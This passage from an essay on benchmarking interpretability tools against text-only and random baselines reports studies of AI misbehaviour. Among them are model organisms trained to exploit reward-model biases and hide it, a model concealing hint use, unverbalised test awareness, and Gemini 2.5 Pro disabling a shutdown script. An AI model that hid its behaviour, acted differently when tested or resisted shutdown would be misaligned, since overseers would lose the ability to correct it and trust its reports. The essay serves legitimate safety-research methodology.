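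A fair test of discovery would compare how many verified findings investigators make with an SAE and how many others make with a simpler tool. Experiments with auditing agents try to do this. It would be useful to include a Frozen Encoder, since its features also have descriptions and people might get ideas from them too.

### How noisy are the benchmarks?

Part of the evidence against SAEs could be a fault of the tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one unchanged SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times and worked out how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is trustworthy. The last column gives the corresponding gaps between trained SAEs and the best frozen version:

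| Test | Smallest trustworthy difference | Gap between trained and frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Automated descriptions | 0.016 | 0.03 |
| Probing, one feature | 0.035 | 0.03 |
| Probing, five features | 0.012 | 0.05 |
| Causal editing | 0.004 | −0.01 |

By this standard, the one-feature probing results don't show whether the trained SAE was better, but its lead in descriptions and five-feature probing is probably real. The comparison is only a rough guide because the thresholds cover the noise in scoring one SAE but not the differences between training runs, which can be larger. Korznikov and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.049 in the trained SAE's editing score over three runs, so a gap of 0.01 in that score is too small to show a difference.

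Chanin found worse problems in other tests in the same suite. Two tests, which delete features to see whether a probe loses the right information, gave some SAEs lower scores the longer they trained. When he compared four similar SAEs, each trained from three random starting points, the best-scoring SAE on several tests was different for each starting point. A researcher who runs such a test once could easily mistake a lucky result for a better design.

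This criticism mostly affects comparisons between similar SAEs. It does little to weaken the evidence that practical alternatives outperform SAEs, because the most reliable test Chanin examined was the one based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. In AxBench, difference of means beat the labelled SAE feature at detection by 0.247, several times larger than any threshold in the table.

### Massive activations and newer repairs

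Training can also go wrong because, in many language models, a few components of the residual stream take on enormous values at certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these *massive activations* put 70–99.9% of the variance along a single direction in the middle layers of ten models. An SAE can therefore get a very high explained variance by reproducing that direction and little else.

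Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The average vector was therefore too easy a reference to beat. A harder reference would match each activation exactly along the main direction and use the average for everything else. Against that reference, the SAEs' skill score is about 0.67 instead of 0.9996.

The same direction makes the most important features unreliable. An SAE can build it from one feature or from many partly aligned features whose other parts cancel out, and standard TopK training doesn't favor either. Each training run therefore learns a different set of features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the model performed when they deleted each one. In the five worst-affected models, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 for 50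 features picked at random.

Their fix removes the main direction before training and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction error outside the main direction fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models tested.

Massive activations are unlikely to explain the disappointing results above. Most of those results came from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the two least affected models. Even without the repair, 87% and 92% of their top features reappeared, respectively.

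Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, report a different weakness in TopK SAEs. They paraphrased texts and checked whether the same features stayed active. For rare features in GPT-2, the chance of staying active fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as the number of features allowed per token rose from 32 to 128, while reconstruction improved. A rare feature often ranks only just high enough to be kept, so a small change in wording can deactivate it. Their modified training raised the chance of staying active by 8.83 percentage points.

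The gains from both repairs are measured against a standard SAE, so they don't show how far a repaired SAE would beat a frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new design, on the same data and with several random starts, and reporting the gap on each score separately.

Trained dictionaries differ from random ones in how often their features reappear across runs. Delisle and Tan found that 44–68% of all the features in their dictionaries had a counterpart in another run with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two sets of random directions in spaces this large would almost never match so closely, so training must have pulled the features towards something in the activations. That could be as simple as the identity of individual tokens, which an untrained network also preserves. Repeating the measurement on an untrained network would show how much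 of the agreement depends on what the model learned.

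## Do tools that read activations beat reading the text?

Some tools that read activations beat reading the text on some tasks. Agents that could see how fine-tuning had changed a model's activations identified the purpose of the training far more often than agents that could only chat with the model. In other tests, a word counter, a document search or a language model reading the prompt matched or beat the tool.

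An auditor investigating a model nearly always has the transcript, so the relevant baseline is one that uses only the text. Suppose a tool flags a conversation because the model is hiding that it used a hint, and the model's written reasoning contains "I shouldn't mention the hint". A keyword search would flag the same conversation. A model computes its activations from the text, so a tool can also succeed by recovering words that the auditor could have read.

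### The Jacobian lens against a word counter

In a comment on Nanda's review, a reader reported testing a published Jacobian lens for Qwen2.5-7B as a detector. The test used a *model organism*, a model trained to have a known hidden behaviour, in this case following hints without admitting it. The reader decided in advance how far the lens had to beat a text classifier to count as better.

The classifier used *TF-IDF*, or term frequency–inverse document frequency, which gives each word in a text a weight:

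weight = count of the word in this text × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

If "the" appears in all 1,000 transcripts, it gets a weight of log(1,000/1,000), which is 0. A word found in only ten of them gets log(1,000/10), or about 4.6, each time it appears. The classifier learns which weighted words go with the hidden behaviour. It does not use word order or activations.

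On held-out data the lens scored 0.746 and the word counter 0.690, so the lens fell short of the margin. The commenter doesn't name the measure but describes a score of 0.591 as chance, so it is probably AUROC. If so, the lens gained 0.056 of the 0.310 between the word counter's score and a perfect one, a skill of about 0.18. The word counter's lead over 0.5 was 77% of the lens's.

The score of 0.591 came from a control in which the commenter ran the lens on the same questions without the hints, but kept the labels from the hinted versions. With no hidden behaviour to find, the lens should have scored about 0.5. The interval around its score (0.532 to 0.659) excludes 0.5, so "chance" is the wrong description. The model may follow hints mainly on hard questions, and the lens may respond to difficulty. If so, part of the 0.746 also comes from difficulty.

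The commenter also found that the lens still scored 0.620 with the model's written reasoning removed, and took this as a sign that the lens detects something the text doesn't show. But that score is within the control's interval, so it may have nothing to do with hidden behaviour.

This evidence is one person's comment about one model and one behaviour, and a newer lens might do better. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the J++-lens shows hidden reasoning steps more reliably than the original. But they compared it with other lenses, so their results don't show whether it would beat a word counter.

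### Descriptions that may only repeat the prompt

Some tools use a second model, the *verbaliser*, to turn the activations of the model under study, the *target*, into sentences. *Patchscopes* inserts one activation vector into the verbaliser along with an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the city is", which the verbaliser completes. *Latent Interpretation Tuning*, or LIT, trains the verbaliser to answer questions about the activations from a whole text.

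Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested both tools on six kinds of fact from earlier evaluations, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The verbaliser was a copy of the target model. For the text-only baseline, they gave the same model only the original text and the question.

| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes | Skill of LIT | Skill of Patchscopes |
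|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 | −0.22 | −1.28 |

Patchscopes lost despite generous scoring. It produced one answer for each layer of the verbaliser, and a single correct one was enough.

These questions are easy to answer from the text. If the text mentions the United States, any model that knows about American money can answer "dollar". The target's activations may also contain "dollar", but a correct answer doesn't show that the verbaliser found it there. LIT did beat reading the text on athletes' sports in Llama (0.84 to 0.76), but it lost in Ministral (0.78 to 0.83).

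Li and colleagues then checked whether a verbaliser could be answering by recovering the prompt. They trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, and gave the reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama along with the questions. Its average score was 0.64, the same as LIT's. This shows that recovering the prompt is enough to match LIT's average score, though it doesn't prove that LIT works this way.

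A further experiment gave the verbaliser information that the target model lacked. The verbaliser often used its own information to answer. This is more worrying than a tie with the text baseline, because an auditor could wrongly attribute the verbaliser's information to the target model.

### Natural language autoencoders

LIT needs training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target:

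1. The verbaliser receives one activation vector and writes a description of it in fewer than 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser when the new vector is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

The score is explained variance, as for SAEs, and the NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

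The score after the first stage of training is a harder reference to beat than the average activation. In that stage, the researchers trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from the text alone, which already produced scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, later training raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71, a skill of 0.53 over that starting point. Some of the gain came from a better reconstructor, so a proper text-only reference would train a reconstructor for just as long on summaries of the text. No tool could beat the full text, because running the target model on it reproduces the activation exactly.

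Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions contained facts that the activations should hold, such as a user's occupation. They concede that a language model given the full text would probably score high on all five of these tests, so they use the tests only to compare NLAs with each other.

The tool's descriptions contain many false statements. One, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. An auditor can check claims about the passage by reading it, but the tool was least needed for those claims. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check.

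### Does the model know it is being tested?

One such claim is that a model suspects a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the transcript if the description of any token referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations.

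NLAs therefore have skill relative to a baseline that searches for explicit statements of suspicion. A harder baseline would be a language model that reads the transcript and judges whether it looks like a test. Benchmark questions often look like tests, and some NLA descriptions even name the benchmark.

When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same every time. A model reading the text might have reacted the same way, since the text had changed. The researchers also added a direction for "being tested" to the activations. This raised the share in all six evaluations they tried, and reversing the direction lowered it. This is better evidence that NLAs read activations, because the prompts stayed the same. But the NLA was detecting something the researchers had added, which may be easier than detecting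 a suspicion the model formed by itself.

Nobody can directly check what Opus 4.6 suspected. To create a case that can be checked, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognises a test, and to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning. The symbol mostly depends on the format of a question, not the purpose of a request. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. In an equal mix of the two, a rule that looked only for multiple-choice options would predict the symbol with an AUROC of about 0.97. Donnelly and colleagues score each benchmark separately so that tools don't get credit for just telling the two apart.

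They tested ten probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens, and *activation oracles*, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation. They built all of these on the original Qwen model, in which § had no special meaning.

To score the lens, they added up the probability it gave to words about testing, such as "benchmark" and "graded". Some versions then subtracted the score for words about ordinary use, such as "customer". Others subtracted the score for a control list of 100 unrelated words, such as "bicycle" and "kettle", which removes any change that affects most words alike. The table gives AUROCs for predicting the symbol just before the model starts to reason:

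| Benchmark | Lens, best word lists | Lens, list from earlier work | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| **Median** | **0.717** | **0.531** | **0.661** | **0.632** |

The BBH row means little because every BBH prompt starts with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. The best lens score has a skill of −7.3 against this first-word baseline. Without BBH, the four medians fall to 0.657, 0.519, 0.527 and 0.562.

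Choosing the best of many versions also raises the scores. Donnelly and colleagues put 12 neutral directions through the same choice of layers as the probes and took the 95th percentile of their scores on each of four benchmarks. The median of these values was 0.692, above the best probe's 0.661. The oracle scores 0.632, while the original model scores 0.362 when asked the same question in the same way. If the original model can also use the best of 18 versions, it reaches 0.580, which cuts the oracle's skill from 0.42 to 0.12. The best word lists for the lens were chosen from 22 candidates, so they need to be compared with the best of 22 uninformative lists.

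Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the tools is reliable. The most promising result is the lens's score of 0.821 on WildChat, where the prompts are real conversations with no shared template. Training a word counter on the same conversations would show how much of that score depends on reading activations.

### Auditing agents with and without the tools

A detector checks for something specified in advance. Auditors often have to work out what to look for, and researchers now test whether tools help with this by giving the tools to AI agents that investigate a model organism.

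Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. One bias was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an agent had to discover that Haiku knew it was exploiting documented biases.

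Some agents with an NLA succeeded without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. According to a summary by Noqta, agents with NLAs succeeded 12–15% of the time, and agents without them less than 3%. Success was several times more common with an NLA, but most investigations still failed, so the skill score is between 0.09 and 0.12 with 3% as the reference.

The result depended on which documents the agents could search. When they could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, they often typed "reward model" and found the study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the problem to be in the later stages and mostly looked there. The NLA helped these agents, so part of its skill came from compensating for a poor search.

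This NLA also started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights held some knowledge of the fictional study. Like the verbalisers that Li and colleagues tested, it might have named the study without finding it in the activation. That matters less here, because the knowledge came from the model under audit either way. Running the NLA on activations from an unaltered Haiku would show how much its output depended on the activations.

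The largest advantage over a text-only agent comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 model organisms, including one trained on false facts about baking cakes and one that had learned to love cats from lists of numbers. Their method has four steps:

1. Run 10,000 unrelated web texts through the model before and after fine-tuning.
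2. Subtract the old activations from the new ones at each of the first five tokens, and average over the texts.
3. Translate the average difference into words with the logit lens and Patchscopes.
4. Add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, which exaggerates whatever the training taught it.

An agent running GPT-5 saw the results and could then send a few prompts to both versions of the model. The text-only agent saw ordinary answers to the same 20 starter prompts and could send up to 50 more. Another model graded both agents' conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad purpose of the training, and higher grades required details.

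| Agent | Extra prompts | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Text only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With five prompts, the agent with activations has a skill of 0.85 on the broad purpose and 0.29 on the details. The paper describes its result on the details as more than 30 times better than the text-only agent's. The ratio is so large because the text-only agent almost never got the details right. The agent with activations still missed them for 70% of the models. The comparison is still convincing, because the text-only agent had ten times as many prompts. The text-only agent did well only on models trained to play a game with a secret word, whose output openly discussed the game.

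The advantage may not extend to commercial models. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training documents with an equal amount of ordinary web text, no agent had an average score above 2. The kind of broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. The researchers present their result partly as a warning that narrowly trained model organisms are unrealistic test cases.

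An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares tools used by an auditing agent. According to Nanda, the Jacobian lens did moderately better than SAEs and about as well as NLAs in some settings, but much worse on reward hacking and on unexpected switches of language. He also questions the answer key because it relied on NLAs, which would favour them. Rankings like this help an auditor choose between tools, but the case for using any of them depends on whether an agent does better with the tool than with the text alone.

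Nanda made an informal comparison of that kind himself. In one of the paper's examples, the lens indicated that Claude had taken some suspicious search results for a *prompt injection*, an attempt to sneak instructions to it through a document. Nanda writes that he wouldn't have thought of this on a first reading. The sample is small, with one expert reading one transcript, but this is the right comparison for a tool meant to suggest ideas.

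### A reference that moves

Text-only methods work best when models write down what they are thinking. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic expects reading outputs and written reasoning to catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both points are reasons to build better tools, but they also mean that an unchanged tool's skill score can rise because the text-only baseline got worse, much as skill against persistence varied with the weather in Mittermaier's study.

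Not every text-only method gets worse, though. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests in which the UK AI Security Institute measured how often two versions of Claude Opus recognised an evaluation. The newer version mentioned it less often without prompting, but identified it far more often when asked afterwards. Suppose an invented tool detects 50% of evaluations in both versions:

| Text-only reference | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Tool's skill on 4.5 | Tool's skill on 4.6 |
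|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted mentions | 11.0% | 2.3% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Asking afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% | 0.43 | 0.08 |

The tool has not changed, but its skill has risen slightly against one baseline and mostly disappeared against the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on asking the model. It may work out the answer only when asked, and a deceptive model may lie. The first is a good reason to prefer activations when an auditor needs to know what the model recognised while it was acting. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model can recognise the test could ask it, provided it answers honestly.

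## How should the score be computed, and what does a failure show?

Besides the tool itself, a skill score depends on the claim, the verification target, the reference, the score that counts as perfect, and the number of versions the researcher tries. A researcher who makes these choices after seeing the results can usually find a combination that makes the tool look better than it is, so most of the procedure comes before the first run.

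1. State the claim precisely enough that it could be wrong. "This probe catches lies that a reader of the transcript would miss" calls for a text-only reference, while "the model learned to represent lying" calls for an untrained network.
2. Choose a verification target that fits the claim. The next token suits a tuned lens, but not a Jacobian lens that is meant to show unspoken steps.
3. Pick the strongest cheap reference that is relevant to the claim, and tune it as carefully as the tool. If the tool gets 20 layers and five settings at each, the reference should get 100 tries too.
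4. Decide how large a lead would matter, and write it down.
5. Run the tool and the reference on the same items. Report both raw scores, and the interval on their difference, beside the skill.

The tuning matters because a neglected reference can account for much of a tool's apparent lead, as it did for SAE probes.

It also helps to test the scoring procedure on cases with a known answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a paper on changes in how models behave, adapts a method that does this. The original method compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and includes cases with a known effect. It also sets *equivalence bounds* in advance, which are the largest differences that still count as negligible. For an interpretability tool, the simplest such check is to score the reference against itself and confirm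 that its skill is zero.

### What counts as perfect?

Suppose a probe for dishonest answers classifies 320 of 400 answers correctly, a score of 0.80, and a baseline that only counts words classifies 296 correctly, a score of 0.74. If a perfect score is 1, the probe's skill is (0.80 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74), or about 0.23.

Now suppose that a random 10% of the labels are wrong. A flawless probe would disagree with those labels and score only 0.90. With that ceiling, the skill is 0.06/0.16, or 0.38.

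The higher figure is the one that correct labels would have given. A method that is truly right about a share *a* of the answers scores

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

because it matches the good labels when it is right and the bad ones when it is wrong. The probe's 0.80 therefore corresponds to a true accuracy of 0.875, and the word counter's 0.74 to 0.80. The skill on correct labels is 0.075/0.20, which is again 0.38. This works only if the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the methods' own mistakes. If a language model labelled the answers by reading them, a text-only reference might reproduce its mistakes and score above the supposed ceiling.

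*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (2019) argues that forecasters, too, often can't reach a perfect score, because the present state of the atmosphere is uncertain. As long as the ceiling stays above the reference's score, changing it can't make a tool that scored below the reference appear to beat it, but a low ceiling makes a small lead look large. Researchers should therefore estimate the ceiling separately, for instance by having people relabel a sample, and report the skill with and without it.

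### How wide is the interval?

With 400 items, each score in the example has a standard error of about 0.02. If the two methods' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.02² + 0.02²), or 0.028. The 95% interval for the lead would be 0.06 ± 0.055. Dividing its ends by 0.26 gives a skill between about 0.02 and 0.44, so the improvement could be negligible or large. Allowing for uncertainty in the 0.26 as well lowers the upper end to about 0.41.

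Testing both methods on the same items usually narrows the interval. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to an exam. If one student scores 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's questions may have been easier, but that excuse disappears if both sat the same paper. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formula:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

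The correlation is positive when the methods tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Suppose the 400 answers divide like this:

| | Word counter right | Word counter wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe right** | 280 | 40 | 320 |
| **Probe wrong** | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| **Total** | 296 | 104 | 400 |

The correlation is 0.62, which lowers the standard error of the difference to 0.018 and gives an interval on the skill of 0.09 to 0.37. Only the 56 answers on which the methods disagree affect the lead, and the probe wins 40 of them. If the errors were unrelated, the same lead would have come from about 83 wins and 59 losses, which luck could produce more easily.

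DelSole and Tippett (2016), in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, recommend a test that uses only these counts. It drops the ties and checks whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced so many wins. According to their table, for 56 disagreements, we can reject equal skill at the 5% level if either method wins more than 35, so the probe passes. They point out that weather forecasts tend to fail on the same events, so tests that assume independence are misleading. In slides for a talk, DelSole added that such tests may have hidden some real improvements in forecasting models.

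*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that pairing can widen the interval when the paired scores are negatively correlated. This could happen if a probe works best where the text is least informative. The paper also warns against using the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred items. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino found in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* that forecasters need a few hundred cases to establish skill at predicting rare events.

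The items must also be independent. If the 400 answers came from ten paraphrases each of 40 questions, and paraphrases of the same question nearly always succeeded or failed together, the sample would provide little more evidence than 40 answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* accounts for this by resampling whole questions.

Averaging over repeated answers reduces another kind of noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that the gap between two typical models must be 11 percentage points to be significant if the comparison ignores that they answered the same problems. The threshold falls to 8 points if researchers compare the models problem by problem, and to 2–4 points if they also average over repeated answers. For a probe or an SAE, the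 equivalent would be to train it several times from different random starts.

Pairing does not stabilize the skill score when the reference is nearly perfect, which is the main reason for printing the raw scores. If a tool makes 8 errors in 400 and the reference makes 12, the skill is 0.33. It would fall to 0 if the reference made four fewer errors and rise to 0.50 if it made four more. In the probe example, where the word counter makes 104 errors, the same changes would move the skill only to 0.20 or 0.26.

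The researcher then compares the interval with the margin from step 4. Suppose that margin was 0.05, the smallest lead the researcher thought would justify recording activations. The paired interval on the lead is 0.02 to 0.10, so the probe beats the word counter, but its lead may be less than 0.05. The researcher could conclude that the two are equally good in practice only if the whole interval lay between −0.05 and 0.05. An interval from −0.10 to 0.12 would show only that the test was too small to tell.

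### The best of a hundred descriptions

These intervals are valid only if the researcher tested one version of the tool. Many interpretability methods search through candidates and report the one that scores highest, and that score is partly due to luck.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, show how large this effect can be. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces about 98–99% of the weights to zero, in the hope that the remaining ones will be easier to understand. The study tested whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters:

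1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write 100 candidate rules for those places, as short Python functions. One rule is "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. Restore the weight only where a rule holds, and measure how much of the damage this repairs. Then restore it only where the rule doesn't hold. A good rule repairs nearly everything in the first case and nearly nothing in the second.
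4. Keep the best rule, and call the weight interpretable if the rule scores at least 0.75 and holds for no more than half of the text.

If the effects at different places add up, a rule's score is the share of the weight's total effect that occurs where the rule holds. A random rule that holds for half of the text should therefore score about 0.5. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use this calculation to argue that chance scores fall well below their threshold.

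This argument works for one random rule and a weight whose effect is widely spread. But suppose a weight's effect comes equally from ten places in the text. A random rule that holds half the time has a 5.5% chance of covering at least eight of them, and the best of 100 such rules has a 99.6% chance. As with circuits, a rule found by search should therefore be compared with the best rule from an equally large search over random rules.

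Rescoring the winning rule on new text removes this advantage, because a lucky rule has no reason to be lucky twice. The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
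| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the original text, Pythia's rate is about a third of the code model's. In the last column, which requires a high average over ten samples and little variation between them, Pythia's rate is less than a thirtieth of the code model's. Nearly all of Pythia's apparent success came from the text used to choose the rules.

The last column probably rejects some good rules too, since a weight can fail because its score is noisy. The rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The study therefore supports the claim that sparse models are easier to describe than dense ones much more strongly than it supports any particular percentage.

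### Findings as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* extends this reasoning to all interpretability findings. It treats an explanation as an estimate, like a survey average, that needs a stated uncertainty and a comparison with explicit alternatives. Researchers must first state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will count errors. For a linear probe, the question is which label each new example has, the candidate explanations are all possible linear classifiers, and the errors are wrong labels.

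The proposed test runs the whole method again on B altered networks that lack the supposed mechanism, then computes

p = (1 + number of altered networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If all 20 random networks do worse than the real one, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If three of 100 do at least as well, p is 4/101, or 0.040.

Comparing BERT with 100 random versions of itself changed the conclusion about film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the random versions.

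The choice of alteration matters as much as the number of networks. Randomly rotating the activations takes little compute, but a linear probe can learn the rotated direction, so its accuracy will stay the same. Rotation is a useful control for claims about individual neurons, because it mixes their activations together.

A low p-value still doesn't show that the explanation is the only one. The paper demonstrates this with a network whose input X is 0 or 1 and whose two units, A and B, both copy X. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. The circuit could be A alone, B alone, or both, and in each case the output stays correct when everything outside the circuit is set to 0. Each circuit therefore has a perfect skill of 1 against an empty circuit, which always outputs 0. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both units but doesn't decide between A and B, which are interchangeable.

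Interventions settle which explanation is correct. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The explanation "B alone" predicts 0, because in that explanation A has no effect. Setting B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way, so the only remaining explanation is the circuit with both units. Without these interventions, we could report only that either pathway is enough.

Some researchers believe that a network runs one particular algorithm and that their job is to find it. The paper argues that they still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. This is persuasive, but the proposed remedy is hard to apply to a large model. In the toy network, it is easy to see which interventions will distinguish the explanations, but the paper acknowledges that finding them in a real network is an open problem. The framework also lets researchers choose questions that favour their preferred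 explanation, as long as they disclose the choice.

### Four readings of a failure

A tool can fail to beat its reference for several reasons, each of which calls for a different test. The tool may have found nothing, the measure may be unable to tell good tools from bad ones, the reference may contain real information about the model or the text, or the task may be so easy that any sensible method succeeds.

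| Possible reason | Further test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool found nothing | Plant a known property in a model, then run the tool and a rival | Only the rival finds it |
| The measure can't tell | Score one method known to work and one known to be useless | They score about the same |
| The reference carries real information | Let one predictor use both the reference and the tool | The tool adds little, and the reference beats guessing on new items |
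| The task is too easy | Repeat the test on harder items | The tool pulls ahead |

Checking the measure first makes sense because the other three tests depend on it. A tie with the baseline isn't evidence against a tool if no method does better than changing nothing, as in some of Korznikov and colleagues' editing tests. Very hard tests can have the same problem if every method scores near zero.

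Testing a tool on planted properties can show that the tool is at fault, as Korznikov and colleagues' test with artificial features did for some kinds of SAE. If a tool finds planted properties but nothing in an ordinary model, that model may have no properties of that kind.

A combined predictor is useful because two methods can have the same score but capture different information. Suppose a probe and a word counter each score 0.74, and a classifier that combines them scores 0.82 on new items. The classifier has a skill of 0.31 against the word counter, so the probe adds information that the word counter lacks. If the classifier also scores 0.74, the probe is redundant for this task.

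*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment in which probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. The model's input vectors, before any layer had processed them, already explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through layers with random weights reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, but the input vectors are a harder reference to beat. A trained layer that explained 42% would have a skill of +0.06 against the random layers and −0.05 against the input vectors. In that case, the layers would have preserved some geographic information without making it easier for a probe to extract.

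To find out whether a task is too easy, researchers should test on hard items chosen without looking at the results of the tool or the reference. For example, they can write pairs of texts that use almost the same words but have opposite labels. Keeping only the items that the reference got wrong would bias the test against the reference. On yes-or-no questions, a coin flip would get about half of those items right and the reference would get none, so the coin flip would appear to have a skill of about 0.5.

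A failure can have more than one cause. In the film-review test, the random versions of BERT preserved real information and the task was also easy. The result therefore shows only that this test can't detect what BERT learned about sentiment, not that BERT learned nothing about it.

### The pragmatic position and its critics

Beating a reference isn't always enough, either. A tool with a skill of 0.2 still has 80% as much error as the reference, and the test may not resemble the problem that matters. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect benchmark score and miss every careful liar. That example comes from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda presented the same position in a December 2025 talk,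 *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

The team wants researchers to measure progress with *proxy tasks*, which are practical tests on today's models that stand in for a problem expected in future models. It says researchers should start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and design new methods only when those fail.

One of the team's examples is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had found no misaligned behaviour in its tests, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. The team acknowledges that such a direction could itself push a model towards misbehaviour, but doubts that it did here.

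In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's reasoning and, without needing to look at its activations, concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Under the pragmatic position, comparison with a baseline is crucial for someone who proposes a method, but someone who reports a fact about a model can instead confirm a prediction that isn't obvious. In one project, researchers noticed that a reasoning model differed from the model it was trained from mainly at words like "Wait", which begin a change of approach. They predicted that the original model could already backtrack, but not at the right moments. A hybrid in which the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's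 performance. The researchers didn't have to show that their way of comparing the models was the best. The prediction still needs a reference, though, such as backtracking at random moments, which might also help.

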